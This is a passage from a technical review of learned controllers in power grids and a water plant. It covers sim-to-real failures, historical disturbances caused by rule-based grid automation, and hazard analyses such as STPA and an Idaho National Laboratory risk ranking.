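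The researchers used one RL algorithm, DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action. They trained three policies for 10 million steps each:

- The first trained in an ordinary simulator, which provides perfect images and pauses until the policy chooses an action. Training took 0.3 days.
- The second received its images from the camera, but the game still paused for each action. Training took 8.2 days.
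- The third used the camera and the keyboard emulator while the game ran continuously. Training took 19.1 days.

The policies then played 100 test games in each setting. A score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches an average human player. The scores in the table are averages of the middle half of the results.

| Trained in | Tested in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Simulator | 11.6 |
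| Simulator | Camera, game pauses | 0.01 |
| Simulator | Camera and keyboard, game runs continuously | 0.02 |
| Camera, game pauses | Same setting | 0.65 |
| Camera and keyboard, game runs continuously | Same setting | 0.49 |

The simulator-trained policy was far better than a human in simulation but hardly better than random on the hardware. The camera alone was enough to cause this drop in performance. Its images were slightly blurred, darker and distorted, though a person could still have played using them. Even the policies trained with the camera failed when the researchers moved the cropped image up by five pixels, with both scores dropping to 0.02.

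Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues report a gap of 11.6 between the policy's scores in simulation and on hardware. The size of this gap depends mostly on how well the policy played in simulation. A policy that scored 1 in simulation and 0.02 on hardware would have a gap of only 0.98, although it would have failed just as completely. The hardware score is more informative, especially when compared with the 0.49 scored by the policy trained on hardware.

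These results probably overstate the problem for a voltage controller. Policies that receive camera images have thousands of inputs that can all change slightly at once, while a voltage controller may have only a few dozen measurements. The researchers also used a standard simulator and did not vary its images to prepare the policy for a real camera. Other learned policies have transferred from simulation to hardware, such as the one Xu and Tran used to balance a pendulum.

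Like the game simulator, many of the simulators in which researchers train grid policies pause until the policy acts, however long it takes. On the game platform, a key press lasts 116 milliseconds, or about seven frames. The test can't show how much this delay would have harmed the simulator-trained policy, because the camera had already reduced its score to almost nothing.

### A prototype in a Jiangsu control centre

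*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype reinforcement learning program in the control centre of the power company of Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. Every five minutes, the program exchanges data with the company's energy management system, the main software for running the grid. It is meant to keep voltages in range and reduce transmission losses without overloading any line. It trains offline first and then periodically on new data from the grid.

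According to the paper's abstract, the policy can calculate effective actions in less than 20 milliseconds. This result comes from numerical studies with snapshots of the actual grid, and the abstract doesn't mention that anyone applied the actions. Such studies calculate what an action would have done to the grid in its recorded state. They test the policy on real operating conditions, including combinations of demand and generation that a training program might not have produced. But the real grid never responds to the actions, so these studies can't reveal any coupling that is missing from the calculation.

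The controller's reaction time also depends more on how often it exchanges data with the control centre than on how fast it calculates. If new data arrive every five minutes, a policy that decides in 20 milliseconds reacts to changes hardly any sooner than one that needs ten seconds. An oscillation that lasts a few seconds could begin and end between two snapshots.

An earlier design suggests how much authority such a program might have. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) presented a program called Grid Mind in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They had funding from State Grid, the parent company of the Jiangsu utility, and thanked two Jiangsu staff members for their ideas. Operators would verify each action before carrying it out, despite the word "autonomous" in the title. The program ran only on a simulated 14-node grid, with a power-flow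 calculation after each action.

In that test, Diao and colleagues left the policy with a 0.1% chance of taking a random action at each decision, a setting that helps during training. In one of the 10,000 test cases, a random action visibly lowered the score, and the policy needed several more attempts to correct the voltages. A program with this setting that acted every five minutes would take a random action about twice a week. A control-room operator might reject the action or assume it was justified.

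### Learning at a Canadian drinking-water plant

Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) used RL methods only to predict sensor readings at a working drinking-water plant in Canada, while the plant's staff and existing automation kept control. The researchers see accurate prediction as a step towards automating treatment, and the data they describe show what a controller would have to handle.

The plant adds chemicals to river water so that the dirt clumps together, then pulls the water through a filter. It records 480 sensor values every second. Several times a day the flow reverses to clean the filter, which changes even the range of valid readings. Sensors gradually get dirty, and their signals change when someone cleans them. In spring, melting snow makes the river muddier. No sensor measures some of the most important influences, such as erosion upstream or a fire in the town.

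The effects of an action also appear on very different timescales. Changing the chemical dose affects filter pressure within 30 minutes, while too high a dose can wear out the filter over months. A controller that learned from short-term results could save money each day while gradually ruining the filter.

The researchers had no accurate simulator of the plant, so their program learned from recorded data. For each sensor, it predicted a sum of future readings, with later readings given less weight by a factor γ, as rewards are in RL. With γ = 0.99, for example, about 95% of the weight falls on the next five minutes. This sum changes more smoothly than a single reading at a fixed time in the future, and the program predicted it more accurately. A version that kept learning during operation also did better than one that stopped after its initial training.

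This last result makes it difficult to turn the predictor into a controller. A fixed policy becomes outdated as the plant changes, but one that keeps learning soon differs from the version engineers tested. As a compromise, engineers could update the policy at set times and test each version before using it. Janjua and colleagues mention a heating and cooling project whose controller learned from new data once a day, but they argue that conditions at a water plant can change within hours.

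Good predictions also don't guarantee good control. Operators normally add more chemicals when the water is dirty, so high doses and dirty water appear together in the records. A program trained only on these records might predict that adding chemicals makes the water dirtier. It also couldn't learn the effect of doses that the operators never tried. For this second reason, the heating and cooling controller's developers avoided training it on operators' data.

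Maintenance shutdowns would add another problem because they leave gaps in the plant's records. The predictor keeps a running summary of past readings to make up for what the sensors miss. After a shutdown, this summary could be as misleading as a voltage history interrupted by an outage, so a controller would have to rebuild it before setting any doses.

### Which trials get reported

Field evidence on learned controllers is scarce. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues reviewed research on RL for buildings, road traffic, trains and river management, and found that most of it had never left the simulator. The three projects that reached a working site in Texas, Jiangsu and Canada differ widely in how much the program was allowed to do:

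| Project | Authority | Duration | Main result | Fallback | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia, Texas | Coordinates inverters and other devices automatically | One day on, one day off | Voltage closer to target | The release describes none | Its developers |
| Jiangsu control centre | Exchanges data every five minutes; the abstract mentions no applied actions | The abstract gives none | Effective actions in under 20 milliseconds, in calculations | In the earlier Grid Mind design, operators verify each action | Its developers |
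| Canadian water plant | None, predictions only | At least a year of data | Learning during operation improves predictions | Unnecessary, because the program controls nothing | The researchers who built it |

Only the Texas trial clearly let an AI controller act on equipment, and the public account of it is a press release from a team that hopes to commercialise the software. That interest is no reason to doubt that the voltage improved. But developers and operators have more to gain from publishing a success than a failure, so successes are likely to be overrepresented in published trials even if every account is accurate.

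Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 utilities try an AI controller and six have serious problems. If half of the successful trials lead to publication but only a tenth of the others do, readers will find about seven successes and probably one failure or none. The failure rate among published trials would average around 8%, while the true rate is 30%.

Results from a single trial can also be selective. If operators switch the controller off whenever the voltage looks abnormal, the remaining hours will look good. The average voltage with the controller on is therefore hard to interpret without a count of how often operators intervened and why. Sandia's release does not give this count.

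It also doesn't report a restart. This is a missed opportunity, because comparing a day with the controller to a day without it requires switching the controller on or off at least once. The voltage in the minutes after switching it on would show whether the handover was smooth, and the team's instruments may well have recorded that voltage. The Jiangsu abstract doesn't mention restarts either. In fusion research, Xing and colleagues reported handovers to a learned policy on real equipment, but these took place during normal operation.

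Engineers have tested restarts in the field, though apparently without an AI controller. *Grid Resiliency with a 100% Renewable Microgrid* reports that engineers started a microgrid from a complete blackout, ran it disconnected from the main grid and subjected it to sudden changes in demand, using precisely timed measurements to record how fast its inverters responded. The microgrid at Texas Tech has a battery, a diesel generator and adjustable loads, so a similar test of an AI controller might be possible there if the data centre had another source of power.

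## Disturbances caused by conventional automatic equipment

Field trials of AI controllers are few and short, but power grids have relied on simpler automation for decades, and investigators have reconstructed several disturbances that it caused or worsened. The equipment in these cases followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, using thresholds, timers and counters, and did not learn from data. The cases show how embedded automation can affect a coupled network, but not how often learned controllers would cause similar disturbances or whether one has already caused an outage elsewhere.

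### Wind turbines that returned to a surplus

On 4 November 2006, high-voltage lines began to trip in northern Germany, and the continental European grid split into three islands. The western island had too little generation, so its frequency fell sharply and more than 15 million households lost power. The north-eastern island had more generation than demand, and its frequency rose above the normal 50 Hz.

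UCTE (2006), then the association of continental grid operators, found that the two islands short of power returned to normal frequency fairly quickly because they had reserves and could disconnect customers. In the north-east, operators had too little control over the generators, and disconnected wind turbines reconnected automatically. This helped keep the frequency there too high for a long time, according to a summary of the findings in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

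The turbines followed a common rule, disconnecting when the frequency left a permitted range and reconnecting once it returned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an island has 10,000 MW of demand, 10,000 MW of conventional generation and 1,500 MW of wind power. The surplus raises the frequency until the turbines disconnect, and supply then matches demand. The frequency recovers only because the turbines are off, but each turbine measures a normal frequency and reconnects, which restores the surplus.

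The rule works only if a normal frequency means the grid can take more power. This is nearly always true on a large, intact grid, because a few returning turbines hardly change the balance. It is not true in an island with a surplus, and the turbine can't detect the difference from its own measurements. Grid operators can solve the problem by blocking reconnection until they have restored the balance, or by requiring turbines to return gradually and reduce their output as the frequency rises.

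### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

A related German rule could have caused a much larger disturbance. Older connection requirements made the inverters of small solar installations disconnect immediately if the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. This was harmless and even useful while there were few of them, since a high frequency is a sign of too much generation. But as solar power grew, the same threshold applied to thousands of megawatts, which could all have disconnected at once.

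The continental grid keeps about 3,000 MW of fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of generation. If 10,000 MW of solar power had been running under the old rule when the frequency crossed 50.2 Hz, a small surplus would have turned into a shortage several times larger than the reserve. The frequency would then have fallen until automatic relays disconnected customers.

The threshold is an extreme case of the steep control slopes discussed earlier. Just below 50.2 Hz, a small change in frequency has no effect on the inverters, and at 50.2 Hz it switches off all of them. The newer German rule replaces this step with a slope. Above 50.2 Hz, an inverter reduces its output by 40% for each additional hertz:

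reduction = 0.4 · P · (f − 50.2)

where P is the inverter's output when the frequency crosses the threshold and f is the frequency in hertz. With 10,000 MW of solar power, a rise from 50.2 to 50.3 Hz now removes 400 MW instead of everything.

The revised rule applied only to new inverters, so from 2012 Germany required owners and grid companies to retrofit hundreds of thousands of existing installations. Some older inverters that couldn't reduce their output gradually as frequency rose received different disconnection thresholds, so that they would disconnect one group after another. Engineers found the problem by adding up the installations under the original rule, before a disturbance exposed it. They could do this because the rule was public and consisted of a single number.

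### One turbine that shook half a continent

On 11 January 2019, a loose connection at a power station in Florida caused oscillations across the whole eastern North American grid. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces the event to a safeguard on a steam turbine. The safeguard is meant to stop the turbine from speeding up dangerously if the generator suddenly loses its electrical load while steam keeps flowing. It compares the power in the steam with the electrical output and closes valves that admit steam to the turbine when the two differ by more than 20%.

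The electrical figure depended on a voltage measurement whose connection had failed, so the controller calculated much less output than the turbine was really producing. It then repeated this cycle:

1. The controller detected a mismatch and closed the valves.
2. Steam power and electrical output both fell towards zero, so the mismatch disappeared.
3. A timer ran out and the valves reopened.
4. The output rose, and the false measurement created a new mismatch.

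The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to trough, with each cycle taking about four seconds. The swings continued for 18 minutes, until the plant's superintendent shut the turbine down.

To guard against a bad measurement, the plant's designers had three separate devices calculate the electrical output, and the control system accepted a value only if two of the three matched. But all three took their voltage from the same connection, so they produced the same wrong value. The plant's protection relays used a different voltage measurement and detected nothing wrong. Brief spikes in the plant's output had given warning every few weeks since August 2018, but they were too rare for anyone to suspect a serious fault.

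A swing of 200 MW is small for a grid of this size, but it spread because its timing was close to one of the grid's natural frequencies, at which groups of distant generators swing against each other. This natural frequency, in the east, is 0.24 to 0.25 Hz, or about one swing every four seconds. The turbine was also in a region where generators swing strongly at that frequency. Power flows as far away as New England moved by about 50 MW.

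The size of such a response depends on the grid's damping. In a simple oscillator pushed at its natural frequency, the swing is 1/(2ζ) times as large as the response to a constant push of the same strength, where ζ is the damping ratio. NERC measured a damping ratio of 12.9% as the swings died out after the shutdown, which gives a factor of about 4. At 3% the factor would be about 17. The eastern grid was well damped that night, so the same fault could have been far more serious when damping was lower. Even so, for reasons NERC could not explain, the voltage swings at one 230-kilovolt node doubled during the event, from about 4 to 8 kilovolts, while the turbine's own swings stayed the same size.

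The turbine drove this oscillation, whereas the one that broke up the western grid in 1996 occurred after the network's own damping had failed. The eastern network would have been stable without the turbine, so a study of its stability would not have predicted the event. NERC asked software companies to make it easier for planners to simulate oscillations driven by a single device.

Operators had trouble finding the source of the oscillation. Their shared telephone hotline was out of order, so regional control centres called each other one at a time and passed on some wrong information. At least one centre took generators off automatic generation control, which had no effect, and several operators were considering shutting down large units for safety. Nobody confirmed the source until hours after the oscillation had stopped. Staff at the plant could not see the alarm that would have identified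 the safeguard as the cause.

NERC recommended that control timers avoid periods between 1.25 and 10 seconds, the range of the grids' natural swings. It also recommended that turbine controls not depend on a single measurement, and that designers consider shutting a unit down automatically when this type of alarm persists. The designers of the original timer presumably chose its period to suit the turbine, without considering how the grid would respond.

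### Data centres that counted voltage dips

In the next case, two rules that were each reasonable combined to remove about 1,500 MW of demand. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. The line's protection worked correctly. It opened the breakers and then, because many faults clear by themselves, tried to put the line back into service. It made three attempts at each end of the line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* lists the six voltage dips that resulted, in which the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal:

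| Dip | Time after the first dip (seconds) | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

The area's many data centres protect their computers with backup power. In most designs, batteries take over during a voltage dip and the load returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some centres use a heavy flywheel with a diesel engine instead, and staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand. Many centres also counted dips, under a rule that NERC (2025) called "3 strikes you're out" in slides for the industry. Typically, three dips within a minute moved the whole facility to backup power, where it stayed until somebody reconnected it.

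When the third dip occurred, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and didn't return for hours. No utility equipment had disconnected it. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 7% above nominal. Neither was dangerous, but operators switched off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down.

The counting rule makes sense for a data centre's owner, because repeated dips suggest that the grid is about to fail, and repeated attempts to restore a line make sense for the utility. How the two interacted depended on timing. If the protection had waited just over a minute before the third dip and kept the later intervals unchanged, no minute would have contained three dips, and a typical counter would not have reached its limit. Planners had no reason to look for this, because they had traditionally prepared for faults that remove generation. NERC advised utilities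 to consider such loads when they time their attempts to restore a line, and to agree with data centres on how fast the centres may reconnect. An uncontrolled return of 1,260 MW of load could disturb the grid as much as its loss did.

The backup systems disconnected the data centres by following fixed rules, without any decision by AI. They would have done the same if the data centres had been running ordinary web servers instead of AI programs.

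### The larger loss of July 2026

Two years later the same region lost more than twice as much demand. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. According to preliminary findings that PJM and the utility Dominion presented on 6 August, 2,970 MW of data-centre load then moved to backup power. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, with 1,099 MW of load, to disconnect.

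PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. This loss of about 3,800 MW was the largest event of its kind that PJM has experienced. The two groups add up to somewhat more than this, perhaps because some load had already returned or because Dominion and PJM measured it differently. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes allowed.

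The second wave makes this event more worrying than the one in 2024, because the data centres had begun to react to each other. It was 37% as large as the first, so the disturbance shrank as it went round the loop, as the small-gain condition requires. But this percentage can vary on the same grid. If more data centres had disconnected at the same high voltage, the second wave could have been larger than the first.

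Eleven weeks earlier, on 4 May, NERC had issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for companies that plan and run the grid. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the organisation had observed both sudden load losses and significant oscillations, which developed within seconds and left operators little or no time to respond.

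Under the alert, planners should obtain each facility's backup-power settings, the voltage and delay at which it reconnects, and the fastest rate at which its demand can change. They should also repeat their studies when an owner changes those settings or changes a facility's use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. In an earlier survey, NERC found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads.

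The alert's strongest request is for grid companies to ensure that faults which clear normally don't cause a loss of this type of load. This excludes reductions that customers initiate themselves, such as the July 2024 loss. For those reductions, planners should study the consequences, and transmission owners should work with customers "where possible" to help equipment stay connected. The alert is not mandatory. Companies had until 3 August to respond, so the July event came too early to show whether the alert worked.

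On 16 July 2026, six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit by the end of the year a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads. PJM expects requirements for staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances to follow in 2027.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The April 2025 blackout of Spain and Portugal affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by two from operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's final report, published in March 2026, which concluded that many factors interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of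 generators. The blackout involved no single faulty rule, and operators took some of the important steps themselves.

Two oscillations preceded the blackout. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* describes the first as a local swing at 0.63 Hz and the second as a swing at about 0.2 Hz between distant parts of the European grid. Spanish and French operators responded under an agreed protocol by reducing Spain's exports to France, connecting more lines within Spain, and changing the control mode of the direct-current link between the two countries. Normally the link's power rises and falls with the phase difference between its ends, as on an ordinary line. In the new mode it carried constant power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, defended the change of mode, saying it had damped oscillations very effectively over the years.

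The measures worked against the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage. A high-voltage line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. Its capacitance supplies a nearly constant amount, while its reactance X absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the power P it carries:

reactive power absorbed ≈ X · P²/V² − (amount supplied by the capacitance)

A 400-kilovolt line about 100 kilometres long might have a reactance of 30 ohms and a capacitance that supplies 65 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power). When it carries 1,000 MW, the line absorbs about 188 Mvar, so it draws the other 123 Mvar from the network and lowers the voltage. At 500 MW, it absorbs only about 47 Mvar, and the surplus of 18 Mvar raises the voltage. Reducing exports lightens the load on many lines at once, so it can raise the voltage in the same way.

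The panel's media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls the voltage increase a natural consequence of the measures and notes that the voltage was still within its operating range afterwards. Other equipment should then have kept it there, and several parts of that equipment were poorly suited to the task:

- Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed was proportional to the power they produced. A plant absorbing 10 Mvar at 100 MW would absorb only 4 Mvar at 40 MW, whatever the voltage was doing.
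- Conventional power stations had to follow their reactive-power targets only 75% of the time. No rule specified how quickly they had to respond, and some fell short even of the 75%.
- Operators switched shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of them because the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest.
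- The highest voltage that Spain permitted was close to the voltage at which generators disconnect.

At 12:32:57, a transformer at a generating site near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose. Another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW more tripped across five provinces within the following second. Each loss raised the voltage further and brought other generators to their disconnection thresholds. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened.

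Automatic emergency schemes in both countries then disconnected customers, but they couldn't stop the collapse. Engineers had designed these schemes for a shortage of generation, when frequency falls and cutting demand helps. Here the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further by reducing the load on lines.

The operators had good reason to act on the oscillations, because a growing oscillation could have split the grid, as one did in western North America in 1996. The briefing doesn't give a figure for how much of the voltage increase came from the protocol and how much from plants that changed their output. The protocol seems to have used up some of the voltage margin and relied on other equipment to restore it. The panel recommends that generators respond to voltage as it changes, that owners correct their protection settings, and that emergency schemes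 account for fast voltage changes. According to Enlit, the panel also wants a common framework for damping oscillations across continental Europe.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several of these failures came from missing or false inputs and did not depend on who or what wrote the rule. The wind turbines of 2006 measured a normal frequency and had no information about the surplus around them. A neural network with the same measurement would have lacked that information too, however well it was trained. In Florida, three calculations agreed because they shared one voltage signal, and a learned controller that depended on that signal would have received the same false value.

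Large numbers of identical devices are another common risk. Germany's inverters shared a threshold, Virginia's data centres shared a way of counting, and batteries that all run the same trained policy could also act in unison. Their maker could correct the policy with a software update faster than Germany retrofitted its inverters, but a faulty update would also reach every battery at once.

Conventional equipment is least comparable to AI controllers in how it responds near a limit. Most of the rules above switch something fully on or off. A learned policy can respond gradually, as the newer German inverters do, and might cause milder disturbances. But it can also react sharply to a small change in input, at points its designers don't know about. Investigators could explain the Virginia event once the data centres' owners told them about the counter. With a neural network, they would need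 the exact version of the policy and a record of its inputs. If someone had kept both, investigators could replay the inputs to reproduce each decision, which might give them a more certain answer than an interview.

These events are also little help in estimating probability, because investigators write long reports when automation fails and none on the millions of times a relay or regulator prevents an outage. The cases show that such interactions happen on real grids, with equipment that worked as designed, but they do not provide a failure rate for conventional controllers, let alone learned ones.

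AI might have helped with some of these disturbances, most likely the Florida oscillation, where operators had measurements from across the grid but needed hours to confirm the source. A program trained on simulated oscillations could perhaps have pointed to Florida within minutes, and a wrong answer would have done little harm as long as people checked it before acting. In Spain, a program that predicted the voltage a few minutes ahead might have prompted operators to reconnect the reactors earlier. But an ordinary automatic switch that connects a reactor when the voltage is high would have addressed the same delay, and engineers could check its rule by reading it. In Virginia, the missing information was the data centres' settings, which no program could have used until the owners provided them.

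## Expert hazard analysis and official risk assessments

Hazard analysts examine a design for ways it could cause harm before anyone builds it. The theories behind their methods date largely from a time when most controllers were people. Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025), a team of three sociologists and two computer scientists, asked in *Organising AI for safety* how well three of these theories apply to AI in microgrids.

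### Three theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in unexpected sequences that operators can't observe or quickly understand. They are also what Perrow called tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack or time to intervene. Power grids were one of his main examples.

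Small failures in such a system can combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. The Virginia event of 2024 fits his description well. The line's protection and the data centres' dip counters each worked as designed, and only their combination caused the loss of demand.

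Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who can deal with surprises, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control, so a system with both properties seems to need opposite kinds of organisation. High-reliability theory holds that one organisation can do both. Its proponents drew this conclusion from studying organisations that ran hazardous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. Local staff have the authority to detect and handle hazards, while the centre keeps an overview and coordinates the response. Staff also train for a wide range of problems, which helps them notice trouble early and improvise.

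These organisations were chosen for their good records, so it is hard to tell how much their practices contributed to those records. The theory also relies on skilled people, whom an autonomous controller partly replaces. Gazos and colleagues conclude that much of the necessary vigilance has to move to the design stage, where AI developers choose the training data, and engineers who know the grid tell them what is missing from it.

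The engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. In her theory, every controller, human or automatic, needs a process model of the system it controls. Accidents become more likely when this model doesn't match the real system, even if no component has broken. The German wind turbines in 2006 followed a rule that took normal frequency to mean the grid could accept more power, which was false in a section that had been cut off from the rest of the grid with a surplus. Leveson's approach is probably the most useful of the three for AI controllers, because an analyst can examine a controller's commands and information without interpreting its neural network.

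### Five descriptors applied to microgrids

From these theories, Gazos and colleagues derived five descriptors, properties that AI might change in ways that make a system more vulnerable.

| Descriptor | Range | Question for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| System behaviour | Linear to complex | Can parts affect each other in ways that are hard to foresee? |
| Mode of control | Tight to loose coupling | Is there time to intervene, or another way to do the job? |
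| Points of control | Central to decentralised | Does one controller decide, or do many local ones? |
| System dynamics | Low to high | How much do demand and weather fluctuate, and how often does the equipment itself change? |
| Adaptive capacity | Low to high | Can the controllers cope with events outside their normal range? |

They applied the descriptors to three functions that researchers have proposed to improve with AI, including short-term load forecasting. A microgrid has little inertia and few customers, so a fluctuation that a large grid would absorb can upset its balance. A better forecast gives operators and controllers time to prepare, which loosens the coupling. But several other functions depend on the same forecast, so an error can affect all of them at once. Neural networks also tend to estimate their uncertainty poorly, so a controller may get no warning that a forecast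 is unreliable.

Fault detection also loosens coupling, because isolating a damaged section keeps the fault from spreading. Learned detectors may recognise more kinds of fault than conventional ones, but larger models take longer to run, and faults in a microgrid require fast decisions. Each new generator or battery changes the network, so developers have to retrain the detector and may introduce an error each time. Simple, fast devices alongside the AI could compensate for its slowness, but they would add equipment and interactions to the system.

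The third function is energy management, which coordinates generators, batteries and loads. A central program can bring down the whole microgrid if it fails. Local controllers can continue without it, but they need reliable communications to stay coordinated. Gazos and colleagues also warn that a program may learn from old records which customers to prioritize in a shortage. If a clinic has moved since then, for example, the program might keep supplying its empty building and cut off the new one.

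The paper argues that AI may loosen coupling while making interactions more complex. This would be a change, since Perrow associated automation with tight coupling. However, the paper also argues that combining several AI modules can tighten coupling again, because each relies on the others' outputs. The research proposals it reviewed considered each function separately and did not discuss such combinations.

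Programs that each pass their own tests could still fail in combination. For example, a forecasting program might underestimate the evening's demand, leading the energy-management program to sell the battery's charge in the afternoon. If a cable fails that night, the empty battery adds nothing to the fault current. The fault detector, which was trained on faults with a charged battery, then misclassifies the weak current as ordinary demand.

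Gazos and colleagues also distinguish between adapting within a system's design and restructuring the system when events exceed what it was designed for. AI can help with adapting, for example by adjusting to changes in the weather. Restructuring still requires people to retrain the AI or redesign the system, and a neural network often can't detect that conditions differ from those it was trained for. The team recommends mapping the links between AI modules, keeping a conventional controller ready to take over, and giving the system a safe way to stop so that people can examine what happened.

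The study is a desk review of research published between 2015 and July 2022, mostly simulations and experiments. The team refined the descriptors while applying them to this literature, so the good fit between the two is not an independent test. No one measured how much time a forecast gains or how many interactions a new module adds. The team's claim that AI controllers can't find truly novel actions because they depend entirely on the system's history also seems too strong. It may be true of a program trained on operating records, but an RL policy can try actions in a simulator that no operator has ever taken.

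### A worked analysis of a reconnection

Leveson's method for finding control failures in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then diagram all the controllers, with the commands each can give and the information it receives. For every command, they ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous. They turn each answer into a requirement and look for reasons the system might violate it.

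Suppose an AI controller decides when a hospital's microgrid, which has a limited supply of diesel, rejoins the main grid after a storm. The losses to prevent are damaged equipment and a hospital without power, and the command to analyse is "close the breaker".

| Unsafe behaviour | How it could cause a loss | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Closes too early | The two sides don't match yet, and the surge of current damages a generator | A relay at the breaker must block closing until its own measurements show a match, and the AI controller must be unable to override it |
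| Closes too late | The controller waits for cheaper electricity, the first attempt fails, and the diesel runs out before the second | The controller must start while there is enough diesel for two full attempts |
| Doesn't close at all | The policy never encountered this situation in training and keeps choosing to wait | If the grid has been healthy for 15 minutes and the breaker is still open, an alarm must call an operator, who can reconnect by a conventional procedure |
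| Closes on stale data | The data link freezes, and the controller acts on a permission that the grid operator has since withdrawn because power is short | The controller must reject any permission more than 30 seconds old |

If one attempt takes 20 minutes, for example, the second requirement means starting with at least 40 minutes of diesel. These times are invented, and a real analysis would have to justify them.

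The relay wouldn't prevent the failure in the last row, because the voltages on both sides could match while the grid is too short of power to supply the hospital, so stale data needs its own requirement. But under that requirement, if the data link stays down for hours, the controller can't get a fresh permission, and the hospital runs out of diesel even though the grid is healthy. The alarm helps only if the local operator can reach the grid operator some other way. In the Florida event of 2019, the operators' shared hotline was out of order, so the designers should provide a backup channel and test it regularly.

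None of these requirements depends on how the neural network works. Engineers can enforce most of them with separate equipment, and the requirements would still apply if the owner retrained the network or replaced it with a conventional program.

The results of an STPA depend on the diagram. If it shows only one microgrid, the analysts have no reason to ask what happens when 50 microgrids reconnect in the same minute and each starts charging its battery at 2 MW. This would add 100 MW of demand to a grid that is still recovering. Including the neighbouring microgrids would prompt that question, and the analysts might then require the grid operator to assign each site a time slot. STPA can therefore miss an unknown connection, as a simulation can, but adding a box to a diagram is much easier than adding a network to a simulator.

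STPA identifies dangerous commands whatever their cause, whereas *Learning to control in power systems* (2020) starts with the risks of learning itself. The paper builds on earlier classifications of AI safety problems and concentrates on four that matter for electricity grids. It illustrates them with two case studies, one on frequency regulation and one on the control of distribution networks. It also shows measures that reduce the risks and offers guidelines for designers.

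STPA shows that closing too late is dangerous, and knowledge of how policies learn suggests why a controller might do it. If the reward includes the electricity bill but not the risk of running out of diesel, training encourages the controller to wait for a lower price.

### How official assessments rank the risks

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, compared uses of AI by how much harm each could cause. They work at Idaho National Laboratory and wrote the paper for the US Department of Energy. For each use, they considered ten kinds of weakness in machine learning, such as false input data or corrupted training data, and judged the consequences if someone exploited them. Their criteria included the size and length of an outage, danger to people, cost and loss of private data. They also rated the consequences of doing without AI. These are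 three of their examples:

| Use of AI | Consequence if a weakness is exploited | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Locating or detecting faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

Autonomous control ranks highest because false frequency or phase measurements could make the controller split the grid or reconnect it at the wrong moment. It is also the only one of the three where using AI looks clearly worse than not using it. The comparison is rough because one column uses four colour-coded levels and the other uses three verbal ratings. Stewart and colleagues warn that a use they rate as moderate could be high-risk in another utility's system.

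The list of ten weaknesses comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. Most of the entries involve an attacker, although two inverters can destabilise each other without one. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the operational risks, and synchronisation between AI controllers among the risks of autonomous control. But none of the ten weaknesses covers this kind of danger, so the ratings hardly reflect it. Some rows in the appendix also seem to be misplaced. Under cybersecurity operations, for example, the appendix describes false thermostat data disrupting a program that manages household demand.

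Their advice is sensible on the whole. They say people should supervise AI that controls a transmission breaker, and no single AI program should have sole responsibility for a critical function. They also suggest giving a program more autonomy in stages as it meets clear criteria, such as making correct recommendations 99% of the time in a pilot. That accuracy would be far too low for frequent decisions. A program that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so it would make about three mistakes daily.

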